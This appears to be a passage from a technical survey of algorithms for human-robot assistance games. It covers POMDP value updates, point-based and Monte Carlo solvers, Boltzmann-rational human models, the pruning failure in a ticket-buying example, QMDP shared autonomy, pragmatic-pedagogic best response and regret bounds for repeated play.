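|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.071 s |
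| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.307 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard method. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 GB.

Going from two recipes to three made the standard method 89 times slower. This roughly matches the growth in the number of plans. In a two-step game, the coordinator has 27⁴ plans to consider with two recipes and 81⁴ with three, which is 81 times as many. With the modified update, the robot has three options per step regardless of the number of recipes, and each extra recipe only adds entries to the α-vectors.

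Adding ingredients increases computation time much more than adding recipes does, for both methods. Each ingredient gives the human another action, and every robot plan must then include a response to it. If the solver has kept N plans for the next step, it can combine them into |A_R| × N^|A_H| plans for the current one. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. That was still a large increase from a fraction of a second, and the modified update leaves |A_H| in the exponent.

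### Planning for a sample of beliefs

For larger games, Malik and colleagues put their update into two approximate POMDP solvers. One is point-based value iteration (PBVI), which plans only for a sample of beliefs and keeps the best α-vector it finds for each, so it stores at most one plan per sampled belief. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) describes how the method alternates between improving the plans and adding beliefs, so that a user can stop it at any time and take the best plan so far. In an ordinary POMDP, PBVI's value estimate never exceeds the true optimum.

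A robot may end up with a belief that isn't in the sample, and it then has to use a plan made for a nearby one. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the value is at most

(R_max − R_min) × ε_B / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, and ε_B is the greatest distance from any belief the robot might reach to the nearest one in the sample. (The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the differences between their probabilities.) One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) comes from the most that two plans can differ over the rest of the game. The other comes from adding up the errors of all the steps.

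The usual proof of this bound applies to a POMDP whose rules stay the same. Here the human's behaviour changes from step to step because the robot's future plan changes. Malik and colleagues address this by treating each step as part of its own ordinary POMDP, with the robot's future plans included in the state.

The guarantee is weak unless the sample is very dense. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the error bound is 400 × ε_B. The total reward in the kitchen never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_B is below 1/400. Even with two recipes, guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.1 over the whole range would take about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs. In a short game, however, the robot can reach only a few beliefs, and a small sample may cover them all.

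Malik and colleagues gave the standard and adapted versions of PBVI an hour each. With three and four ingredients, both reached the highest possible value of 0.9025, which is a reward of 1 discounted over two steps at a factor of 0.95. Standard PBVI found a plan worth 0 with five ingredients, while the adapted version reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven.

Adding recipes made the problem harder. With four recipes, adapted PBVI reached a value of about 0.68 and standard PBVI reached 0.45. If every success is worth 0.9025, the pair made the right meal about three-quarters of the time with the adapted version and half the time with the standard one. So an hour of adapted PBVI wasn't always enough to find the best plan, even though exact value iteration with the same update had solved the problem with six recipes and two ingredients in under a second.

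### Searching by simulation

The other approximate solver is partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which plays out many simulated games and builds a tree of the histories it has seen. In Malik and colleagues' version, each simulation goes as follows:

1. The search draws a goal from the robot's current belief.
2. It picks the robot action with the highest average reward so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
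3. It picks the human's action in the same way, using separate averages for the goal it drew.
4. It simulates the result and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a history that isn't in the tree. From there, both players act at random.
5. It adds the total reward to the averages for the actions along the way.

The averages in step 3 are estimates of the human's Q-values. They come from games in which the robot replies to her actions, so this solver also assumes that she knows how it will respond. She learns this gradually, by trial and error inside the simulation. Early in the search, she is responding to a robot that hasn't yet settled on its replies.

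Malik and colleagues prove that, with suitable exploration, the estimated value converges to the optimal one and its average error shrinks in proportion to log N / N after N visits. They argue that the search tries every human action infinitely often, so the average value recorded for each action approaches its true Q-value. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP, for which POMCP was already known to converge. This argument is delicate because the human's true Q-values depend on the robot's replies, which the same search is still learning.

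The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good plan after any particular number of simulations. Malik and colleagues limited the game to two steps in a pilot study with people. They did this because longer games required POMCP, and they couldn't be sure its solutions would be optimal or equally good from one run to the next.

They compared the adapted solver with standard POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a related method for teams whose members can all see each other's actions. With four recipes and four ingredients, 30,000 simulations gave these average values:

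| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Standard POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |

The ranges overlap, so this comparison alone is not decisive. But standard POMCP struggles because the coordinator has so many options to try. Each player has five, so the coordinator has 5⁴ × 5, or 3,125, at the first step. If 30,000 simulations were spread evenly, each option would get fewer than ten tries. In the adapted version, the robot has only five options.

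The differences were clearer with more ingredients. With two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly once there were more than four ingredients, and FV-POMCP handled more but with erratic results. With six and seven ingredients, only the adapted solver could solve the game in 30,000 simulations. When all three methods had 500,000 simulations on the six-ingredient game, the adapted solver converged fastest. One of the solved kitchens had about 10¹⁰ states.

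They also tested the method on a version of RockSample, a standard POMDP problem about a Mars rover. The rover moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks to sample. The human knows how much each kind of rock is worth to science, but can drive the rover for only part of the day. The rest of the time, the rover drives itself and relies on what it has learned from her route.

An action in this game is a whole route, so the number of actions grows quickly with the number of moves per turn. The rover has 5 options with one move per turn and 13 with two. Standard POMCP and FV-POMCP both ran out of memory almost immediately with two or more moves. The adapted solver found the optimal policy for two moves each within two hours.

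Two hours is fine for a planner that runs overnight, but much too slow for a robot that has to respond to someone in a kitchen. Fisac and colleagues had already pointed out that formulating the game as a POMDP doesn't make it tractable in general. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still considered this kind of planning intractable while the robot is running, despite the exponential improvement.

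## Putting a noisy human into the same update

To allow for a human who makes mistakes, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum in their update with an average of her Q-values, weighted by the probability that she takes each action:

α_σ(s; θ) = Σ over a_H of π_H(a_H | Q(s, ·; θ, σ)) × Q(s, a_H; θ, σ)

Here π_H can be any rule that turns a list of Q-values into probabilities. A rational human puts all the probability on the highest value. A Boltzmann-rational human weights each action by exp(β × Q). An ε-greedy human takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random. The update takes the same time and memory as the rational version.

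The constructed two-step kitchen shows how the average changes a plan's score. The robot starts with meat. If the human adds bread, the robot adds more bread under the original plan and tomatoes under the changed plan. The right meal earns 1.

| Human | Original plan, sandwich | Original plan, soup | Changed plan, sandwich | Changed plan, soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
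| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The two plans tie when the human is rational, but when she is noisy, a plan scores higher if it leaves her more good first moves. The original plan leaves her two if she wants a sandwich (bread or nothing) and only one if she wants soup, so a robot that thinks she probably wants a sandwich now has a reason to prefer that plan.

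This sensitivity to the number of good moves can also mislead a solver. If a programmer listed white and brown bread as separate actions, the Boltzmann rule would predict that the human reaches for bread more often, although nothing about her had changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem in the block game by treating equivalent placements as a single action.

### What the noisy human still has to foresee

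The average relaxes only the assumption that she chooses optimally, and her Q-values still come from the robot's actual plan. Malik and colleagues require this because the game would stop being interactive if she ignored the robot's future behaviour.

The human also foresees her own mistakes. At β = 1, a human who has made a good first move in the kitchen picks the right last move only 48% of the time. The α-vector includes that risk, so under the original plan, when she wants a sandwich, she values a good first move at 0.48 and makes such a move 62% of the time.

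*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) uses a different Boltzmann human, who plans as if she will make no mistakes after the current move. She would value the same move at 1 and make a good first move 73% of the time. The two humans behave differently even though both have β = 1, so a β estimated with one model can give wrong predictions in the other.

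The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the right meal earned 5 instead of 1, a human with β = 1 would behave exactly as she does at β = 5 in the table.

The solver needs both the rule and its β to compute the average. The same requirement appears in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), which studies games where a leader moves first and a noisy follower responds. The leader can compute its best strategy once it knows the follower's costs and rationality coefficient.

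A robot could try to learn β instead. Kleine Büning and colleagues let it infer β and the reward function together over repeated episodes, starting from a prior over each. They fix the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β would otherwise predict the same behaviour from her. In simulations with β = 10, the robot's estimate of the reward improved as it watched her respond to different policies. But the robot announced its policy before every episode, so she always knew how it would behave.

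### The Boltzmann equilibrium of Fisac and colleagues

A year before Malik and colleagues published their update, Fisac and colleagues had solved the game for a Boltzmann-rational human in another way. They adapted a model of teaching from cognitive science, by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in which a teacher picks examples with the learner's beliefs in mind and the learner knows it. In their version, the human's Q-value depends on the robot's belief b, and she sees the robot's action before choosing her own. Three equations define the solution:

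π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × the expected value of Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R; θ)

In the last line, a′_R is the robot's best action for its new belief, and a′_H is the human's next noisy choice. The equations are circular because her Q-values depend on what the robot will believe after her action, its belief depends on how likely she was to take that action, and that likelihood depends on her Q-values. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a set of Q-values and interpretations that agree with each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and look for a fixed point at each step.

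In the game with a red and a blue button, suppose that β = 1, the reward is 1 for the right object and 0 for the wrong one, and the human is equally likely to want either. If the robot takes a blue press to mean the blue object, she presses the button that matches the object she wants 73% of the time. After a blue press, the robot assigns 73% probability to her wanting the blue object, so it fetches that object, as she expected. This convention is therefore a fixed point, and so is the reverse, in which a blue press means the red object.

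Now suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the blue object. Even if she pressed the matching button 73% of the time, a red press would raise its belief in red only from 20% to 40%, and it would still fetch the blue one. Her press then makes no difference, so she has no reason to choose carefully and presses at random. If she wants the red object, she cannot get it. A perfectly rational human could still use the buttons to tell the robot what she wants.

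In a longer cooking game with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared this equilibrium with standard inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human ignores what the robot is learning. The pair made the right meal this often:

| Human | Boltzmann equilibrium | Human ignores the robot's learning |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 29% | 24% |
| β = 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| β = 5 | 97% | 46% |
| Rational | 100% | 71% |

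A fairly noisy human (β = 2.5) who teaches does about as well as a perfectly rational one who doesn't. These simulated humans follow the model exactly and know the robot's belief.

Malik and colleagues allow many choice rules besides Boltzmann's, which is an advantage over this method. But they haven't proved that their solver is optimal for a Boltzmann-rational human, the case Fisac and colleagues were solving.

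### Where the proof needs a rational human

Malik and colleagues prove optimality using the maximum, which the generalized update doesn't have, and they offer no separate proof for that update. Yet their algorithm still prunes after each step, keeping only the plans that are best for at least one belief.

A constructed example shows how this can go wrong. A human wants a train ticket to either Rome or Paris, with equal probability. She presses one of two keys, and the robot buys a ticket. A ticket to the right city is worth 1. A ticket to the wrong city is worth 0 if it is refundable and −10 if it isn't. A "harsh reply" means buying a non-refundable ticket.

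The solver works backwards, so it compares the tickets first. If the robot believes with probability p that she wants Rome, a refundable ticket to Rome is worth p and a non-refundable one is worth p − 10(1 − p). The harsh reply is never better, so the solver discards it. (The two tie when p is exactly 1. If the right non-refundable ticket were worth 0.99, the harsh reply would be worse at every belief and the example would work the same way.)

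The solver then moves back to the key press. With β = 1 and refundable tickets, the human presses the right key 73% of the time, and the plan is worth 0.73. With non-refundable tickets, the difference between her two Q-values is 11 instead of 1, so she presses the wrong key only about once in 60,000 tries, and the plan is worth about 0.9998. The solver never evaluates the non-refundable plan because it has already discarded the replies that plan needs.

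The table shows what happens for other penalties. In the last column, she believes the ticket is refundable when it isn't.

| Loss from a wrong ticket | Her error rate if she knows | Value if she knows | Value if she doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.9998 | −1.96 |

A small penalty makes even the informed human slightly worse off, because she doesn't become careful enough to make up for it. The general rule comes from differentiating the Boltzmann average. If the human takes action a with probability p(a), the average changes with Q(a) at the rate

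p(a) × [1 + β × (Q(a) − average)]

This is negative when Q(a) is more than 1/β below the average. Improving the outcome of such an action lowers the plan's value, because she then takes it more often. Pruning replaces worse replies with better ones, which is safe only if doing so never lowers the plan's value.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, study a related flaw in the Boltzmann average. The maximum, the plain mean and the ε-greedy average are all "non-expansions", meaning that the result never changes by more than the largest change in the inputs, but the Boltzmann average can change by more. They give a two-state problem in which repeated planning with the Boltzmann average has two different stable answers, and a learning algorithm that uses it never settles on either. Their alternative, mellowmax, is a non-expansion and never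 falls when one of its inputs rises.

Pruning remains safe for an ε-greedy human, as modelled by Malik and colleagues. Suppose the robot swaps one of its replies for another that is better given the belief it will then have. The pair gains even if the human doesn't change her choices, and switching to a new favourite action can only add to the gain. Her rate of random choices stays at ε whatever is at stake. In the ticket example with ε = 0.1, she presses the wrong key 5% of the time, so refundable tickets are worth 0.95 and non-refundable ones only 0.45.

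This argument fails if she doesn't foresee her own slips. Kleine Büning and colleagues construct a game in which an ε-greedy human can take a certain reward of 1 or enter a risky branch that yields 2 if she plays it correctly. A slip there loses so much reward that the branch's expected value is barely above 0, but she plans as if she won't slip, so she enters. If the robot commits to an action that makes the branch worth exactly 0, she takes the certain reward instead, so an action that is worse within the branch improves the outcome of the whole game.

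### A better plan that depends on commitment

A solver could avoid the pruning problem by keeping every plan. The generalized update scores each plan correctly for a human who fits the model, so the solver could pick the best. This is feasible for the two-step kitchen, which has 1,024 plans, but a third step would raise the number to about 4.4 trillion.

The approximate solvers don't help here. Point-based value iteration keeps only the best plan for each belief in its sample, so it also drops the harsh replies. The Monte Carlo search favours whichever reply has earned the most on average after each key press, which is again the refundable ticket.

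The equilibrium of Fisac and colleagues excludes harsh replies for a different reason. Their robot chooses the best action given its belief at every step. Suppose the human expects a non-refundable ticket, so she chooses her key carefully and presses the one for Rome. The robot is now 99.998% sure that she wants Rome, but a refundable ticket is still slightly better, so it buys one. A human who foresees this has no reason to be so careful and goes back to pressing the wrong key 27% of the time. Harsh replies help only if the robot commits to them in advance and she knows it.

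*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction for competitive games. A rational player can either commit to a strategy before a noisy opponent responds or play a best response to the opponent's noisy behaviour. When both players are rational and their interests are strictly opposed, the two approaches earn the same payoff. Against a noisy opponent the payoffs can differ, and the best commitment may include an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does.

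Finding the best commitment has been proved NP-hard in competitive games with several moves and hidden information, so no efficient general method is likely to exist for them. The proof doesn't settle how hard assistance games are. The problem gets easier if the opponent's choice probabilities depend only on how the options rank, not on how much they differ in value. This is true of an ε-greedy human but not of a Boltzmann-rational one.

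Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that in cooperative games with a Boltzmann-rational partner, the robot may have no policy that is best from every state. Step-by-step planning depends on such a policy. In their counterexample, the human can take a reward x at once or move to a second state, where the robot decides whether the pair gets a smaller reward y or nothing. With x = 3, y = 1 and β = 1, a robot that grants y earns the pair 2.76 on average. If the robot commits to granting nothing, the human chooses x more often and the average rises to 2.86. But once the human has reached the second state, the robot does better by granting y, so no policy is best from both states.

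They also offer an approximate planner that proceeds as if a best policy for every state existed. It keeps one set of values for what will actually happen and another for what the human expects. They tested it on random problems and on a maze in which the robot unlocks doors while the human moves a cart. The planner earned more reward than a robot that followed its half of a plan made for two rational players. The advantage was largest when the human was noisiest and almost disappeared at β = 20. So modelling the human's noise can help even when the plan isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

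It is less clear that a designer should want the harsh plan back. The plan works because the Boltzmann rule predicts that her errors will almost vanish when a mistake costs more. For non-refundable tickets to beat refundable ones, her error rate has to fall from 27% to below about 2.4%. Someone who presses the wrong key because the keys are close together may not improve that much, whatever the ticket costs. She also has to know which kind of ticket the robot will buy. If the chance that she wrongly believes it is refundable exceeds about 9%, the refundable ticket is better, even if she fits the Boltzmann model perfectly.

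## One-step games: a single round of best responses, and learning over repeated play

Much of the computation in solving an assistance game goes into planning for every belief the robot might hold later. If the robot were sure to know the goal after the next step, it would face one hard decision followed by ordinary planning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which the human's next action reveals her goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a one-step game that repeats many times, often with a new goal. Their algorithms are fast, but the proofs hold only if the human behaves in very particular ways.

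### Planning as if the goal were about to be revealed

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut for POMDPs called QMDP. The solver pretends that all uncertainty will disappear after the current step. It works out how good each action would be for each goal if the robot knew the goal from then on, and averages these values over the robot's belief:

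Q(b, a_R) = Σ_θ b(θ) × Q(s, a_R; θ)

Each term comes from an ordinary planning problem with a known goal, so the solver never has to plan over beliefs. The average is optimistic because the robot will usually know less than QMDP assumes, and it gives the robot no reason to gather information. Suppose a person is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich and reveals nothing unless the robot asks. The right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95. The robot can cook one of the meals now, ask her, which subtracts 0.1 from the reward, or wait. Under QMDP, cooking is worth 0.5, asking 0.85 and waiting 0.95, because QMDP assumes the robot will learn which meal she wants whether or not it asks. So the robot waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step.

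This flaw matters less when the human reveals her goal without being asked. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) used QMDP, also known as hindsight optimization, to help people steer a robot arm towards one of three objects. The user keeps moving the joysticks, so the robot gets information about her goal anyway.

They model the human as literal, with some noise in her steering. Their solver uses this model only to update its belief about her goal. To compute the Q-values, they assume that she will let go of the joysticks and the robot will finish the job alone. The solver then has no future human actions to predict, so mistakes in the human model can't affect that part of the calculation. They also exclude the robot's own movements from the belief update. If the robot moved the arm towards the cup because it inferred that she wanted the cup,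 and then counted the arm's position as evidence, it would become more confident in its first guess without learning anything new from her.

Ten people with experience in robotics tried this system and a simpler one, which predicts a single goal and helps more as its confidence rises. They grasped objects faster and with less joystick input when the robot used QMDP. But they tended to prefer the simpler system, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the simpler system) to 7 (QMDP), though the difference from neutral wasn't statistically significant. Some users who liked the QMDP system let the arm do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while users who preferred the simpler one often pushed against the robot. Those who only nudged the arm had clearly adapted to the assistance, but the human model assumes that users don't adapt. Javdani and colleagues acknowledged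 this assumption and hoped to remove it by treating the interaction as a game.

QMDP did better on a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people steer a fork towards a bite of food on a plate. A system that had to predict the goal before helping was active only 31% of the time and took an average of 29 seconds to become confident enough to start. With QMDP, the robot could help immediately by moving towards all the bites together, and users preferred it. The program could also update the robot's action 50 times a second, fast enough for joystick control.

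### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend QMDP to two players by assuming that both will know the goal after the current step and then act as a perfectly coordinated team. The value of a pair of actions under this assumption is the oracle value, Q^O(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The assumption is too optimistic for most games, just as it is with one player. But in an assistance game, the human can make it true by choosing an action that reveals her goal.

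Whether she can do so depends on how the robot interprets her. In the block game, goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The chain of players starts with H0, a human who works as if she were alone. If she is perfectly rational, she always places her block at the side when the goal is A. When the goal is B, either place is correct, so she picks each with equal probability.

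R1 is a literal robot that expects H0. If its prior probability for goal A is b and it sees a block at the side, its new probability is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is as confident as R1 can get from one move, a limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an inference ceiling. With b = 1/2 the ceiling is two thirds, the same confidence that the literal robot reached after watching someone stay on the pavement. With b = 1/3 it is one half. When b is below 1/3, R1 still thinks goal B is more likely, so it places its own block on top.

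Suppose b is 0.2 and the human wants goal A. If she places her block at the side, R1 gives goal A a probability of only 1/3 and puts its block on top. If she places her block on top, R1 gives goal B a probability of 1 and puts its block at the side. Both sequences complete the shape for goal B, so she can't get the shape she wants. Making her more rational doesn't help, since the formula already assumes she is perfectly rational. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, attributes the ceiling to the assumption that she acts in isolation.

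The same thing can happen whenever every good action for one goal is also a good action for another. If k actions are best for goal A and m are best for goal B, including all k of the first set, the ceiling is

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action. More goals can make the problem worse. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, and a block at the side is the only good move for the first goal but one of two good moves for each of the other three. If the first goal is the right one, R1 gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + 3/2), or 40%, after seeing that move.

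### How one round of best responses breaks it

The next player in the chain is H2, a human who knows she is dealing with R1 and anticipates its reply. R1 is slightly noisy here. It chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule with its own rationality coefficient, β^R, separate from the human's β^H. With b = 0.2 and β^R = 1, the values of her two moves are:

| Human's block | R1's belief in goal A | Chance that R1 replies at the side | Value under goal A | Value under goal B |
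|---|---|---|---|---|
| side | 1/3 | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| top | 0 | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If H2 wants goal B, she now has a reason to prefer the top. A block there makes R1 certain of her goal, while a block at the side leaves it in some doubt, so R1 makes fewer mistakes in its reply when she plays the top. H0 was indifferent between these two moves. As β^H grows, H2 comes to always play the top for goal B and the side for goal A.

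R3, the pragmatic robot, expects H2. When it sees a block at the side, it is certain that she wants goal A, even if it initially thought goal A very unlikely. It places its own block at the side, and the pair earns the full 2 points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot corrigible (correctable by the human) in this game because she can get either shape whatever the robot believed at the start.

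An action has *pedagogic leverage* towards a goal if it is among H2's best actions for that goal and none of those actions is best for any other goal. If each goal has at least one such action, a single move reveals the goal. A further condition, *zero-cost pedagogy*, requires that the human can signal any goal while the pair still gets as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game meets this condition because each signal is also a correct placement. The office-supplies game doesn't, because the human sometimes has to give up reward on her own turn to send the right signal.

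A game that meets both conditions is *action-separable*. Their main theorem is that in such a game, H2 and R3 form a jointly optimal pair in the limit of perfect rationality. This holds because her action reveals the goal, so from then on the robot can plan with full knowledge. She loses no reward by signaling, so the pair earns the oracle value for every goal, which no pair of policies can exceed. The theorem also covers long games, because the goal is uncertain for only one step, exactly as QMDP assumes.

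### How rational the human has to be

The theorem takes both β^H and β^R to infinity, and the order matters. Suppose R1 made no mistakes and b were 0.2. R1 would place its block on top if the human placed hers at the side, and at the side if she placed hers on top. Both of her moves would earn 2 if she wanted goal B and 0 if she wanted goal A, so H2 would have no preference and R3 would learn nothing from her move. Her move is therefore informative only because of small differences in how often R1 makes mistakes, and these differences shrink as R1 becomes more rational.

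When b is below 1/3, the difference between H2's two options shrinks in proportion to exp(−β^R × κ), where

κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b)

To keep the signal clear, β^H has to grow faster than exp(β^R × κ). When b is 1/3 or more, β^H doesn't need to grow exponentially. At the other extreme, as β^R approaches zero, R1 replies almost at random whatever the human does, so she has little reason to choose carefully when she wants goal B. β^H then has to grow faster than 1/β^R.

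For b = 0.2, their formulas give the lowest β^H at which R3 replies correctly to a block at the side:

| R1's rationality, β^R | Human rationality needed, β^H |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 545 |
| 20 | 428,000 |

A β^H of 2.7 is quite plausible for a careful person in this game. With a β^H of 545, she would have to choose the better move 80% of the time even though the two moves differ in value by only 0.0025.

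A designer can avoid the worst rows because R1 is imaginary. The actual robot is R3, and β^R is a setting in its program, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac set to 1 in most of their plots. Even at β^R = 1, the β^H the robot needs rises from 2.7 to about 267 if it initially gives goal A a probability of 1% instead of 20%. So a noisy real user would find the robot hardest to correct when it was most confidently wrong. A real user must also prefer the same moves as H2. In the block game she could do this by following a simple rule (side for A, top for B), but H2 chooses its moves by reasoning about R1's prior, inference method and rate of mistakes.

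### A fast algorithm for a narrow class of games

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn the chain into an algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, or PPBR. Given a state and a prior, it works as follows:

1. It computes which actions are best for H0 under each goal.
2. For each human action, it computes R1's belief and R1's noisy reply.
3. It uses those replies to compute H2's value for each action under each goal, and finds her best actions.
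4. If an action is best for two goals, or if signalling a goal would cost reward, it reports that the game isn't action-separable and stops.
5. Otherwise it returns a table of which actions signal which goal.

The robot then looks up the human's action in the table to find the goal, and helps with it. The running time is O(|Θ| |A_H| |A_R|). With ten goals and four actions for each player, the product is 160, whereas the coordinator had about 4.2 million options at every step. But PPBR needs the oracle values as input, and in a long game a planner has to compute them by solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal.

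The conditions exclude many games. Each goal needs its own signal, so there can't be more goals than human actions. This rules out the example with two buttons and three kinds of food, and certainly the Minecraft game. When one action is best for several goals, it narrows down which goal the human has but doesn't identify it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case to future work.

PPBR also fails on some games that are easy for people. In one, the human presses a blue or a red button and the robot fetches a blue or a red object. H0 ignores the robot, so both buttons are equally useless to her. R1 therefore learns nothing from a press, H2 has no reason to prefer either button, and PPBR reports that the game isn't action-separable. Yet the two players could succeed every time by matching the colors. The chain can amplify a difference between two actions only if H0's preferences already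 contain one, as they do in the block game, where H0 never plays the top for goal A.

### Learning together over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the requirement that the players start with a good way of communicating. In each round of their game, the human sees her current goal and acts, the robot replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Only what the players have learned carries over to the next round. The robot sees its reward, so it can learn by trial and error which replies work.

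They measure success by *assistance regret*. After T rounds, they find the single pair of policies that would have earned the most on the actual sequence of goals, and compare:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned)

With α = 1, this is the full shortfall from the best pair. A smaller α sets a lower target. An algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because the average shortfall per round then approaches zero.

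Their algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. That target can be modest, as the food example shows. Suppose the human has two buttons and, over 1,000 rounds, wants apples 500 times, bread 300 times and cheese 200 times. The best fixed pair, apples and bread, succeeds 800 times, so the target is about 506 successes. A robot that ignored her and always fetched apples would succeed 500 times. But this is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithms may do much better on a game like this.

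### Choosing a menu of replies

If there are N goals, M_H human actions and M_A robot actions, the number of policy pairs is M_H^N × M_A^M_H. With ten goals and four actions each for the human and the robot, there are about 268 million pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues pair each robot policy with the human's best response to it, as in the modified Bellman update, which leaves only the 4⁴ = 256 robot policies to compare. The number of robot policies still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, and with 20 human actions there would be about 1.1 trillion.

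To get around this, they treat the robot's policy as a set of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the robot's reply. A set like this is a kind of menu. The human looks through it and picks the pair that is worth most for her current goal:

V_θ(S) = max over (a_H, a_A) in S of r(a_H, a_A; θ)

where S is the menu and a_A is the robot's reply. Each human action can appear on the menu only once, because the robot can't promise two different replies to the same action.

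This function is *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding an item to a menu never helps more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu. Suppose there are six equally likely repair jobs and the human can press one of two buttons to get a toolbox. Box A works for jobs 1, 2 and 3, box B for jobs 4, 5 and 6, and box C for jobs 2, 3, 4 and 5. On an empty menu, box A adds three jobs. If the menu already has box C, box A adds only job 1.

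The example also shows why finding the best menu can be hard. A simple method that always adds the most useful item would start with box C, because it covers four jobs, and end up covering five. The best menu, boxes A and B, covers all six. But the simple method gets fairly close, and diminishing returns make such good approximations possible.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first imagine a central planner who controls both players. The planner's algorithm allows fractional menus, in which a button might be 60% box A and 40% box C. Allowing fractions makes the problem smooth enough for standard online optimization methods, which adjust the fractions after every round. The planner then randomly rounds the fractions to get an actual menu.

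The 63% comes from the rounding. Suppose the human has four actions, and the fractional menu gives each action a 1/4 share of the toolbox she needs. The shares add up to 1, so the fractional problem counts this as a complete success. If the planner draws the reply to each action independently, the chance that at least one of the four actions gets her the right box is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. With more actions and smaller shares, the chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

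### Why a better guarantee is unlikely

A better rounding method wouldn't raise the guarantee. Choosing toolboxes for buttons is an instance of *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to get closer than a factor of 1 − 1/e to the best answer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any maximum coverage problem can be written as an assistance game, with the items as goals, the sets as robot actions, and k human actions that serve only as signals.

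They extend this to learning. For any α above 1 − 1/e, no algorithm that takes polynomial time per round can have regret that is polynomial in the size of the game and grows meaningfully more slowly than T, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with errors on only one of the two answers, and most computer scientists believe that it doesn't contain all of NP. The limit applies even to a planner who controls both players, so it isn't caused by people being hard to predict.

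The exact solver built by Malik and colleagues still has the number of human actions in an exponent. An exact method that removes that exponent for every game is very unlikely to exist, because maximum coverage is already hard in a one-step game with no noise. Some games, such as the block game, can still be easy.

### What the human has to do

Without a central planner, the human and robot have to coordinate their learning. They learn poorly if both react to every failure. In the two-button game, suppose the human starts with the natural convention and the robot with the reversed one. The robot fetches the wrong object, and both switch. Now the human uses the reversed convention and the robot uses the natural one, so they fail again, and they could repeat this cycle forever.

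Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve this by making the human stable and the robot adaptive. In every round, the human runs the central planner's algorithm on the list of her past goals to get a policy for herself and one for the robot. She then takes the action her own policy assigns to her current goal, whether or not the robot is following the policy computed for it.

The robot's part is simpler. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, and each one learns from rewards which reply works best. The robot only needs to know which actions it can take and observe its rewards. When the human's policy stays the same for long enough, the robot's replies become about as good as the planned ones.

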